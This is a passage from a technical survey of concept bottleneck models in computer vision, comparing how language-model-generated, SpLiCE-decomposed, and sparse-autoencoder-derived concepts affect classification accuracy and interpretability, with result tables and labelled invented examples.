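The prompt affects accuracy because it determines what kind of concept the generator lists. In one of Knab and colleagues' tests on HMDB51, action concepts gave 77.1% accuracy and object concepts gave 73.4%. This 3.7-point gap is several times larger than any difference between the Qwen sizes on the same dataset.

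The same filters can affect generators unequally. Label-Free CBM's 30-character limit would delete GPT-3's 38-character butterfly description but keep most of LLaVA's attributes. A wordy generator would lose more concepts and end up with a shorter list. One remedy is to ask every generator for more short phrases than needed, then draw the same number at random from each filtered list.

Comparisons of concept generators also need to use the same rule for choosing concepts. Gare and colleagues kept GPT-3's pool of descriptions and CLIP fixed, but used training images to choose five descriptions for each class. Accuracy without class names rose from 15.5% to 19.4%.

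A generator's answers also vary from one run to the next. Knab and colleagues sent GPT-5 the same request five times, and its lists for Breakfast included one of 128 concepts and one of 223. Accuracy varied only moderately between the lists. Still, a half-point difference in accuracy between two generators means little if each supplied a single list. A fair test would collect several lists from each generator and train a new classifier on each list.

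### How the scoring model limits the gain

A model that generates better concepts can help only if the scoring model can detect them. If CLIP gives two images the same embedding, they get the same score on every concept, so no list of concepts can separate them. More often, CLIP's scores differ, but too little to be useful.

For example, a strong generator might point out that one warbler has an unbroken ring around its eye and a similar species has a broken one. A weaker generator might mention only the first bird's yellow throat. Suppose CLIP's average scores for the two species are 0.251 and 0.250 on "unbroken eye-ring", and 0.27 and 0.22 on "yellow throat". To separate the species by one point in the logit, the classifier needs a weight of 1,000 on the eye-ring but only 20 on the throat. If the scores also vary by 0.01 from photo to photo, that variation shifts the logit by 10 points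 through the eye-ring and by 0.2 through the throat. The classifier does better to ignore the eye-ring, even though a birdwatcher might find it the more reliable sign. (All the scores are invented.)

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for LaBo, which depends on CLIP recognising what GPT-3 describes. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, report results consistent with this limit. They added GPT-3's descriptions to class names and tested four versions of CLIP. The descriptions raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.5 points on ImageNet but by only 0.4 to 1.8 on the CUB birds, whose classes differ in finer details. CLIP may have failed to recognise these details, or GPT-3's descriptions may have omitted them. Repeating the bird test with a stronger language model and the same four versions of CLIP would help distinguish these explanations.

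In MoTIF, changing the scoring model affects accuracy far more than changing the generator. With concepts from the 30-billion Qwen, accuracy on Breakfast rises from 55.1% with RN50 to 87.5% with PE-G/14, the strongest scoring model in the study. On HMDB51 it rises from 66.2% to 83.0%. Some of this gain would occur with any concept list, because better image embeddings help a linear classifier regardless of what the concepts mean. However, MoTIF compared generators using only the two weakest scoring models, which are the least likely to reveal an advantage in fine detail.

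### Generators from 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of bottleneck concepts from the year's leading models. Recent papers still rely on older generators. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for CBMs, takes its machine-written concepts from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale (2026) give GPT-4 as their example of a generator in *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning*, which uses concepts to decide which new classes a network should see most often as it learns in stages.

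## SpLiCE: decomposing image embeddings into words

CLIP still has to recognise the attributes a generator writes, however good the generator is. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that works in the opposite direction, from CLIP's embeddings to words, without asking any model for attributes. SpLiCE searches a fixed vocabulary for a few words whose embeddings add up to the embedding of an image. Its purpose is to show what CLIP embeddings contain, but averaging the words over all the images of a class also gives a list of concepts for that class.

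In an ordinary bottleneck, CLIP scores each concept separately, so a tiger photograph scores high on "striped fur", "fur with stripes" and every other phrase about stripes. SpLiCE instead describes the image as a sum of words. Once the sum includes one of these phrases, the others add almost nothing new and can be left out.

### A vocabulary taken from captions

Bhalla and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that covers whatever CLIP may have learned, regardless of the task. They collected the most frequent words and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, the public set of image–text pairs used to train most versions of CLIP, after filtering out sexually explicit and similar captions. They then pruned the list so that no two entries' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, the threshold that Label-Free CBM uses for near-synonyms. They also dropped any two-word phrase whose embedding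 was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings, because the phrase added nothing to the separate words. The final vocabulary, which includes "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party", has the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases.

The source of the captions seems to matter little. On CIFAR-100, 10,000 words from the captions of MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, worked almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION. Cutting either list to 5,000 lowered classification accuracy.

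This procedure does not check that a word describes something visible, so the vocabulary contains "flickr" and "last post", which are common in captions but useless as concepts.

### Bringing images and words together

CLIP embeds a photograph closer to its own caption than to other captions, but image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of the space. On MSCOCO, Bhalla and colleagues found that two random images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, as did two random captions, while a random image and a random caption averaged close to zero. Each kind of embedding forms a narrow cone around its own average. Adding up word embeddings with positive weights always gives a vector inside the cone of words, so it can't match an image embedding.

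SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding, estimated on MSCOCO, from each image embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each word embedding, then rescales every vector to length one. Afterwards, the average similarity is about zero among images, among words, and between images and words. The SpLiCE paper checks that the subtraction doesn't discard anything important by decomposing the image average itself. The result was "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which concern photographs in general rather than any subject. The average might be less suitable for images unlike those in MSCOCO, such as x-rays, and words describing how they differ from MSCOCO images could then appear in every decomposition.

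### Finding the weights

Let z be the centred image embedding and let C be a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, each holding the entry's centred embedding. The list w contains one weight per entry. Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum Cw points in nearly the same direction as z. Checking every set is impossible, since there are about 10³⁵ ways to choose just ten entries from 15,000. SpLiCE solves an easier problem instead:

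minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight at least 0

The first term is the squared distance between the sum and the image. The second penalizes ‖w‖₁, the total of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Words that don't reduce the distance enough get a weight of exactly zero. Values of λ around 0.2 to 0.3 left between 5 and 20 words per image for most datasets.

The effect of λ is easiest to see with entries that are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles to one another. Each weight can then be found separately. If s is a word's similarity to the image, the part of the objective that depends on its weight is w² − 2sw + 2λw. This is smallest at w = s − λ, or at zero if s − λ is negative:

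w = max(0, s − λ)

Here is an invented tiger photograph with λ = 0.25:

| Word | Similarity to the image | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| grass | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| zoo | 0.1 | 0 |

"Tiger" is twice as similar to the image as "grass" but gets seven times the weight, because λ lowers both values by the same amount. The weights therefore aren't proportions of the picture. With λ = 0.05, the weights would be 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05, and all three words would remain.

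The 15,000 entries in the real vocabulary can't all be at right angles, because CLIP's space here has only 512 dimensions. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "big cat", with a similarity of 0.5 to the image, 0.8 to "tiger" and 0 to the other two words. "Tiger", with its weight of 0.35, already accounts for 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 of that 0.5. The remaining 0.22 is less than λ, so "big cat" gets no weight, although it is more similar to the image than "grass" is. In another photograph, where "big cat" has a similarity of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.5, "big cat" would get the weight and "tiger" none. This keeps near-synonyms from appearing together in the description of a single image, but they can still share the weight across a class.

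Bhalla and colleagues don't allow negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. They also tested whether CLIP places opposites in opposite directions, which would give their vectors a cosine similarity near −1. For 71 pairs of antonyms, the average similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. Words paired with their negations, such as "tiger" and "not tiger", averaged 0.61 even after centring. A negative weight on "day" therefore wouldn't represent "night", so SpLiCE needs both words in its vocabulary.

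SpLiCE assumes that CLIP represents a combination of things as a sum of their embeddings. To test this, the team pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank image and approximated the collage's embedding with a weighted sum of the two originals' embeddings. The best weights on ImageNet were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the real embedding. This result gives only rough support for the assumption when the objects are separate. The experiment doesn't test combinations of an object and its attributes, such as a bird and the colour of its crown, which matter more for a bottleneck.

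### From single images to class concepts

To describe a class, SpLiCE decomposes each of its images and averages the weights. Four invented photographs of monarch butterflies show how this works:

| Word | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| butterfly | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| lilac flowers | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| orange | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
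| fence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Taking the highest averages as concepts gives "butterfly", "lilac flowers" and "orange". The average for "lilac flowers" would also be 0.09 if all four images had a few lilac petals in a corner, so it helps to check the individual weights too.

Bhalla and colleagues found "lilac flowers" among the main concepts for ImageNet's monarch butterflies. This reflected the actual images: when they looked through the validation set, nearly half the monarch images contained purple flowers. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing words among the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". At least 70 of the 600 images of women show them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

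A prompt that contains only the class name can't uncover such quirks, since LLaVA would be unlikely to mention purple flowers when asked about monarch butterflies. Prompting it with every image could uncover them, but the selection step might still discard them. The 70 images make up about 12% of the class "woman", and Mehra and colleagues keep only four attributes per class besides its name. Keeping only the four words with the highest SpLiCE weights could also drop "swimwear".

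The words can also reflect quirks of CLIP. For the ImageNet class "kimono", "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every image showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP itself, or the captions it learned from, associates kimonos with dolls. In a list of class concepts, "doll" looks as credible as "lilac flowers", so a reader has to check the images to see whether a concept appears in them.

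Users can also remove an unwanted word. In the Waterbirds dataset, most landbirds in the training images appear in front of land, so a classifier learns to rely on the background. A linear classifier trained on SpLiCE weights recognised only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. Removing the weights for "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases containing "forest" raised this to 60%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. The team already knew about the background problem, but it was also visible in the decompositions, where "bamboo" had the highest weight of any word for landbirds in the training set and almost none for waterbirds.

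### Comparison with prompted concepts

SpLiCE chooses its words based on the actual images and needs no cleaning of commas or preambles. However, many of its words make poor concepts for a bottleneck. Across several datasets, it chose mostly nouns and gave adjectives and verbs lower weights. Bhalla and colleagues think that a noun often covers the attributes too, since "lemon" already implies "yellow" and "fruit". This makes the description shorter, but the word "lemon" doesn't explain to a user why a photograph was classified as a lemon.

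SpLiCE's vocabulary is meant for any task, so class names are not removed from it. Many CIFAR-100 class names, such as "tiger" and "mouse", are common single words and are probably in the vocabulary. If a user deleted them, as Label-Free CBM does, SpLiCE would have to describe a tiger with other words, which could be attributes like "stripes" or the names of similar animals.

SpLiCE's vocabulary has no suitable name for the ImageNet class "curly-coated retriever", so the main words for the class were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues call this a perfect description of a black retriever with a poodle's coat. It is easy to understand, but "poodle" only names what the dog resembles, while a user looking for visible features would need a phrase like "tight black curls". A prompted generator can write that phrase, but SpLiCE's entries have at most two words.

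### What the words keep and lose

To test how much information the decomposition keeps, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt each image's embedding from its words and added back the image average. CLIP then classified the rebuilt embedding by comparing it with the text "A photo of a" followed by each class name. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from words |
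|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

The rebuilt embeddings were still not very close to the originals. By cosine similarity, the caption vocabulary was often no better than 15,000 random vectors, though it was much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps an image's meaning and loses other details that CLIP encodes, such as lighting. This is plausible, but accuracy on broad classes can't show whether meaningful details were lost too. A description that keeps "bird" but loses the colour of the bird's crown would do well on STL10 and badly on a dataset of bird species.

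The results on ImageNet suggest that such losses occur. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE struggled there because many of the classes are species or breeds that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. Accuracy matched the original 55.2% with 512 nonzero weights, as many as the embedding has dimensions, but an explanation that long is not readable.

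Given the improvement from adding class names, high accuracy on the other datasets may show that the vocabulary contains the class names rather than that it describes the classes well. If a vocabulary contains "tiger", for example, that word alone is enough to classify an image of a tiger correctly.

SpLiCE is mainly used for interpretation, but Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on its weights, which turns it into a concept bottleneck model. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) covers only the first use, describing SpLiCE as a tool whose weights do not feed a classifier. Bhalla and colleagues report 95% on CIFAR-100 with as few as three words per image, compared with 97% for a linear probe on the full embeddings. These figures are hard to reconcile with other work, such as PS-CBM, which reached 87.3% with a much larger image encoder.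 The 95% may measure something other than ordinary test accuracy, so it isn't good evidence that three words are enough.

### The test with a language model's concepts

Bhalla and colleagues also replaced their vocabulary with concepts that a language model had written for earlier methods, including Label-Free CBM. They kept the rest of SpLiCE the same and decomposed CIFAR-100 images. The rebuilt embeddings were significantly less similar to the originals, and CLIP classified them significantly less accurately.

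This shows that the caption vocabulary is better for rebuilding CLIP embeddings, which SpLiCE needs to do, but not that caption words make a better bottleneck for a particular set of classes. A bottleneck doesn't have to rebuild the embedding, so it can ignore anything in the image that doesn't help separate the classes. A language model's list of tiger features isn't meant to cover the grass, the lighting or the camera angle, all of which affect the embedding.

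The two vocabularies probably also differed in size and in whether they contained class names. Label-Free CBM's list for all of ImageNet has only 4,380 concepts, and the test with 5,000 words showed that a smaller vocabulary alone lowers accuracy. A fairer test for bottlenecks would take the same number of concepts from each source, remove the class names from both and train the same linear layer on each set.

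Allowing negative weights in SpLiCE made the rebuilt embeddings slightly more similar to the originals, but the chosen words matched human captions less well because many named things that weren't in the image. Leaving out the centring made the results worse on every measure.

A user study compared SpLiCE's explanations with those of Label-Free CBM and IP-OMP. IP-OMP also builds sparse sums, but it uses concepts written for the task and allows negative weights. Participants saw 20 random ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly, each with the six most important concepts from two methods. They rated the concepts from 1 to 5 on relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction and informativeness. SpLiCE scored significantly higher than both other methods on relevance to the image and on informativeness.

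Bhalla and colleagues don't claim a significant difference in relevance to the prediction, which matters most for a bottleneck. SpLiCE also had an advantage on relevance to the image, because it selects words that describe each picture, while a bottleneck's most important concepts are those that favour the predicted class. The study used only correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether the explanations help users notice mistakes.

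### Running time

SpLiCE must solve a separate optimisation problem for every image. Mehra and colleagues, who tried it as a source of concepts for choosing coresets, report that it can take up to three hours for 50,000 images, or about 0.2 seconds per image. At that rate, ImageNet would take a little over three days. For CIFAR-100, SpLiCE would take about a third of the nine hours they report for prompting LLaVA with every image, but 36 times as long as prompting LLaVA once per class.

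They rejected SpLiCE for this reason and did not test a coreset chosen with its words when they compared concept sources, so it is unknown whether training images chosen with SpLiCE's concepts would have been better or worse than those chosen with LLaVA's.

The decomposition could probably be made faster. Bhalla and colleagues wrote a solver that processes 1,024 images at once on a GPU and gives about the same results as the standard one, while Mehra and colleagues don't specify which solver they used. Describing a class also doesn't require decomposing every image. Decomposing 20 images from each CIFAR-100 class would take about seven minutes even at the slower rate, and a term as common as "lilac flowers" would probably still appear.

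### Later versions and their limits

Other researchers have applied the same decomposition to new kinds of embeddings. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses it to compare CLIP's text embeddings of classes before and after training adjusts the prompt. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies it to the vectors that models produce from geographic locations.

SpLiCE gives each word a single, fixed direction, so the stripes of a tiger and those of a zebra share the vector for "stripes", however different they look. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) addresses this limit by giving each concept a range of directions learned from image embeddings, and uses text mainly to label them. Larger embeddings may also need more concepts. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which proposes a statistical alternative to SpLiCE, found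 that with the same number of concepts, its reconstructions were less faithful for a CLIP model with 768 dimensions than for one with 512.

Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, criticised SpLiCE for treating every image separately. Nothing in SpLiCE's objective encourages it to describe similar images with similar words. Their method, GRACE, trains one network on many images and then applies it to new ones without solving a new optimisation problem for each.

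GRACE first computes the CLIP similarity between an image and every concept. A small network lowers the scores of concepts that don't matter for that image, and a softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. GRACE then sums the concept embeddings with these weights and rotates the result towards the region where image embeddings lie. Training requires each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to those of other images, though not equal to it, and two rebuilt embeddings to be as similar to each other as their originals were. Further terms in the training objective favour few concepts per image and similar concepts for images with the same label.

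Peirone and colleagues compared GRACE with SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R, a 2025 method that finds concepts in captions written by a generative vision-language model. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and how often the right caption ranked first for an image in two sets of captioned photographs.

| Embeddings | ImageNet | Flickr30k captions | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | 67.2% | 51.9% |
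| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 45.7% | 44.2% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 48.5% | 41.8% |

SpLiCE loses 19 points on ImageNet, which fits its weakness on species and breeds. GRACE recovers only about five of those points, despite training on labeled ImageNet images. GRACE's lead on the captioned photographs is more convincing because it didn't train on those datasets. The vocabulary isn't the main reason for the lead, since GRACE scored 47.4% on ImageNet with words from LAION captions.

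Peirone and colleagues also tested a version of EXPLAIN-R that replaced the captions a model generated for each image with the concepts that had the highest CLIP similarities to it, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.5% on ImageNet, from 15.5% to 26.7% on flowers and from 45.9% to 55.7% on food. However, the share of Flickr30k images whose caption ranked first fell from 45.7% to 37.8%. Generated captions seem to help with caption matching but not with classification. Generating them also takes a lot of compute, about 3,000 GPU-hours for the 3.8 million video clips in another of the team's experiments.

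The weights differ more than the accuracies. Peirone and colleagues trained sparse classifiers to recognise the setting of a video, such as cooking or sport, from the concept weights alone. The classifiers used 633 concepts on average with SpLiCE's weights and reached a mean average precision of 86.1%, compared with 28 concepts and 73.3% with GRACE's. That 13-point loss is substantial, although the team calls GRACE "slightly less accurate". Anyone building a bottleneck would have to choose between a classifier that people can read and a considerably more accurate one.

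They also found that SpLiCE puts most of its weight on a few words. In their examples, deleting one of these words greatly lowered SpLiCE's similarity score for two similar videos but hardly changed GRACE's. SpLiCE is therefore more sensitive than GRACE to a word that CLIP gets wrong. But this sensitivity is useful when a user corrects a word in a bottleneck and wants the correction to have an effect.

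GRACE also provides evidence on whether a language model can supply the vocabulary. For videos of everyday activities, Peirone and colleagues compared words from human-written captions with concepts that GPT-5.4 listed as likely to appear in such videos. They measured how well the similarity between two videos' concept weights correlated with human judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The full caption vocabulary of 2,139 words scored 0.563, GPT-5.4's 414 concepts scored 0.523, and a caption vocabulary pruned to 343 words scored 0.514. The language model's list was therefore about as good as caption words at a similar size, which suggests that vocabulary size may partly explain why a language model's list did poorly in SpLiCE's own test.

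## Learned dictionaries whose entries a vision-language model names

SpLiCE's fixed vocabulary may have no entry for something that CLIP responds to, such as the particular curve of a duck's bill. A learned dictionary instead starts from the embeddings of real images. An algorithm finds directions that recur in them, and a vision-language model then names each direction from the images that match it best.

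### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The algorithm is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an embedding from a few active units. For an image embedding v, it computes

h = ReLU(A(v − b) + a)

v̂ = D h + b

ReLU changes negative values to zero, so h lists how strongly each unit responds to the image, and most of its entries should be zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one unit, and v̂ is the rebuilt embedding. Training sets the matrices A and D and the offsets a and b to minimise

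‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

averaged over the training images. Unlike SpLiCE, which minimises a similar sum with fixed words, an autoencoder learns its directions. One pass through the trained network then gives the activations for any new image.

This objective does not refer to language, so one unit may respond to striped fur and another to a mixture of things with no common name.

### From directions to concepts in PCBM-ReD

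*Concepts from Representations*, by Gong, Zhang and Dou, builds a bottleneck from such directions. Its method, PCBM-ReD, trains one autoencoder per dataset on the CLIP embeddings of the training images. The autoencoder has four times as many units as the embedding has dimensions, so the default CLIP model, with 768-dimensional embeddings, gives 3,072 candidate directions.

For each direction, the method takes the 20 images that activate it most. Llama 3.2, an open vision-language model with 11 billion parameters, describes each image in two rounds. For bird photographs, the first prompt asks for the species and all the visual features that lead to that conclusion. The second asks for a short summary of the bird's appearance without the species name. DeepSeek-V3 then proposes ten short concepts based on what the 20 summaries have in common. A program replaces any remaining class name with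 the general category, as in LaBo.

DeepSeek-V3 also scores every candidate from 1 to 10, and PCBM-ReD keeps those above 6. The prompt asks for concepts that are visible, help to tell the classes apart and avoid shortcuts such as the background. In one example, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. (The prompt also requests "subjective" features and warns against "objective evaluation", so the two words have probably changed places.)

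The last step selects the concepts that best rebuild the image embeddings. If vᵢ is the embedding of image i and t_c the text embedding of concept c, the error of a concept set C is

error(C) = Σᵢ min_β ‖vᵢ − Σ_{c in C} β_c t_c‖²

At each step, the program adds the concept that lowers the error most. Near-synonyms of a chosen concept therefore tend to be added late or not at all. The program also skips any concept whose text embedding is an exact combination of those already chosen. This selection needs no class labels, unlike LaBo's.

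At this stage the bottleneck no longer uses the autoencoder's learned directions, which only supplied ideas for concepts. An image's embedding is expressed as a weighted sum of the names' text embeddings. The weights are the image's concept scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from the sum. A direction that responds to duck bills may lead to the name "stout beaks", and the bottleneck then uses whatever CLIP associates with those words.

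### Accuracy against language-model concepts

Gong and colleagues compared PCBM-ReD with LaBo on the same CLIP model:

| Dataset | PCBM-ReD | LaBo | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.48% | 83.97% | 83.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.27% | 86.04% | 87.48% |
| CUB birds | 84.80% | 81.90% | 84.54% |
| DTD textures | 81.44% | 77.30% | 81.68% |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 81.39% | 81.39% | 83.18% |
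| Average of 11 datasets | 86.97% | 85.72% | 87.38% |

PCBM-ReD's largest gains over LaBo are on textures and birds. It shows no gain on skin lesions, which a general vision-language model may not be able to describe in the right terms. With an older CLIP encoder, it also beats Label-Free CBM, by 70.0% to 65.1% on CIFAR-100 and 72.0% to 62.4% on the birds.

PCBM-ReD uses far fewer concepts than LaBo, which usually uses 50 per class, or 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for the bird dataset. The table's source doesn't list PCBM-ReD's sizes, but no concept vector can be an exact linear combination of the others, which limits the set to 768, the number of dimensions. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset, average accuracy had nearly levelled off at 300 concepts.

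A small concept set can still produce long explanations. Gong and colleagues describe each image as a sum of a few key concepts, but their search for the right number of nonzero weights starts at 650, whereas SpLiCE typically uses 5 to 20. With 650 weights, which can also be negative, the text embeddings can rebuild almost any image embedding, whatever the texts describe. Without training on class labels, CLIP classified 72.90% of ImageNet images correctly from the original embeddings and 72.89% from the rebuilt ones. PCBM-ReD therefore comes close to a linear probe largely by construction, and the top three concepts shown to users may account for little of the prediction.

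The lead over LaBo also has more than one cause, because PCBM-ReD changes the scoring as well as the concepts. Accuracy was considerably lower when Gong and colleagues used ordinary CLIP similarities as scores. Their best evidence for learned directions is a test that used the same selection and scoring for every source of concepts. Concepts from learned directions gave higher accuracy than concepts from a language model or common words from WordNet, a dictionary database.

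### Concepts from the classifier being explained

PCBM-ReD works with CLIP's embeddings. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an existing classifier, such as a hospital's model for skin lesions, whose users want to know what it has learned. Its method, mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), trains an autoencoder on the classifier's internal activations and discards units that almost never respond.

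GPT-4.1 names each remaining unit. It receives ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group are as similar as possible to the first, so the name has to capture a specific difference. If the answer contains a class name, the program queries the model again. The program then merges units with nearly identical names.

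De Santis and colleagues warn that a name is "only a hypothesis" about what an autoencoder unit does, so they train a new concept layer for the bottleneck instead of using the autoencoder's units. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept for whether the named concept is present, and the new layer learns from these labels.

They compared M-CBM with Label-Free CBM, adjusting both so that five concepts on average make up 95% of the contributions to a class's score:

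| Dataset | M-CBM concepts | M-CBM accuracy | Label-Free CBM concepts | Label-Free CBM accuracy | Original classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 278 | 73.7% | 208 | 58.1% | 76.7% |
| ISIC2018 skin lesions | 73 | 72.8% | 35 | 61.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 72.2% | 4,523 | 62.2% | 76.2% |

On ImageNet, M-CBM is ten points more accurate than Label-Free CBM with little more than half as many concepts. The gap narrows when each prediction can use more concepts, averaging 4.6 points on ImageNet and 3.1 on the birds over limits from 5 to 30. Part of the advantage may also come from GPT-4.1's labels, since Label-Free CBM relies on CLIP's scores. Another bottleneck, with 535 concepts from a language model and labels from an object detector, reached 69.1% on the birds under the five-concept limit.

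M-CBM depends heavily on the model that names and labels the concepts. De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, a large open model. Its names were more generic and more alike, so merging left only 1,768 concepts for ImageNet, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. On the bird dataset, accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. The ImageNet drop is much larger than any difference between generators of prompted concept lists when the classifier was retrained for each list. Worse labels could explain much of the drop.

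Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet.

### Common words in place of learned directions

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *V2C-CBM*, also start from images but don't learn a dictionary. To avoid the long and non-visual concepts that language models write, they use a vocabulary of common English words and combinations such as "white bear", some with a relation like "has a" in front. They remove entries that contain class names.

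The method then uses images to choose which vocabulary entries to keep. It first searches 200,000 unlabelled ImageNet images for those that CLIP matches best to each class name. It finds the five entries closest to each of these images and keeps the 500 that occur most often for the class. It then repeats the matching on the class's own training images and uses the most frequent entries as concepts, apparently 50 per class as in LaBo.

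V2C-CBM's accuracy is close to LaBo's: 84.1% against 84.0% on ImageNet, 83.0% against 81.9% on birds and 60.7% against 61.3% on aircraft. With only one labelled image per class, V2C-CBM averages 57.8%, compared with 63.0% for LaBo. A single photograph may not show the feature that matters, whereas GPT-3 can list it from the class name.

The concepts are short, but the filter for non-visual words is less successful because it relies on CLIP's scores. The top three concepts for the brambling, a finch, include "common bird", and two of the three for a hot pot are "hot bowl" and "hot dishes". One concept for polar bears is "white enclosure", which suggests that many of the bears pictured were in zoos.

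### Autoencoder features and LLaVA-NeXT's captions

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, tested how reliably a learned dictionary detects attributes, compared with having a vision-language model describe every image. ConceptScope is a tool for finding biases in image datasets. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches. It trains an autoencoder with 32,768 units on CLIP's representations of ImageNet images and keeps the 3,103 units that seem interpretable.

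For each attribute in six labelled datasets, Choi and Lim used training images to find the unit that detected it best and to set a threshold. For comparison, LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA, wrote a detailed caption for each test image, and a language model judged whether the caption implied the attribute. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of images with the attribute in which the method detects it.

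| Attributes | Autoencoder precision | Autoencoder recall | LLaVA-NeXT precision | LLaVA-NeXT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Textures | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Faces | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Actions | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

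The autoencoder's main advantage is recall. LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions were often accurate but incomplete. For example, they called blond hair "light-colored" and omitted that a man on a riverbank was fishing. Concept sets pooled from image descriptions have the same problem, although an attribute missing from one caption may appear in others.

The comparison favours the autoencoder, because Choi and Lim chose its units and thresholds with labelled examples, while LLaVA-NeXT was given no information about which attributes mattered. Asking LLaVA-NeXT directly whether the person has blond hair would be a fairer test. The comparison also didn't use the units' names, so the results would be the same even if the best detector of blond hair were named "yellow objects". The results show that the units carry information about these attributes, but that information is useful only if users also get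 the right names.

### When a name doesn't fit its direction

A unit's name can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to striped fur and is active on 100 of 1,000 images. Precision here is the share of the images that fit the name that also activate the unit, and recall is the share of the activating images that fit the name.

| Name | Active images it fits | Inactive images it fits | Precision | Recall |
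|---|---|---|---|---|
| wild animal | 95 | 300 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| striped fur | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| tiger | 35 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

If tigers activate the unit most, the top 20 images may all show tigers, and "tiger" will look like a perfect name. Showing the model only the strongest examples encourages names that are too narrow. Adding contrasting images, as in M-CBM, mainly helps prevent names that are too broad. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which deals with features of language models, uses a separate test for each error. One generates new examples from the description, many of which won't activate the feature if the description is too broad. The other checks the description against examples known to activate the feature, which shows whether it is too narrow.

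None of the image methods above reports such figures for its own names. In PCBM-ReD, DeepSeek-V3 rates how useful a name would be for the task, not how well it fits the direction. Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations of correctly classified images. The volunteers judged whether the concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the prediction. PCBM-ReD scored higher overall than both LaBo and a version of itself without DeepSeek-V3's scores. It did worse than LaBo on food, probably because a finished dish is hard to describe without naming it.

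This study checks the names against images, which is the more relevant test for PCBM-ReD because its bottleneck no longer contains the directions. Some names are still poor. The top concepts for a Tibetan terrier include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", and those for the passion flower mention the "Passiflora genus", which is the class name in Latin.

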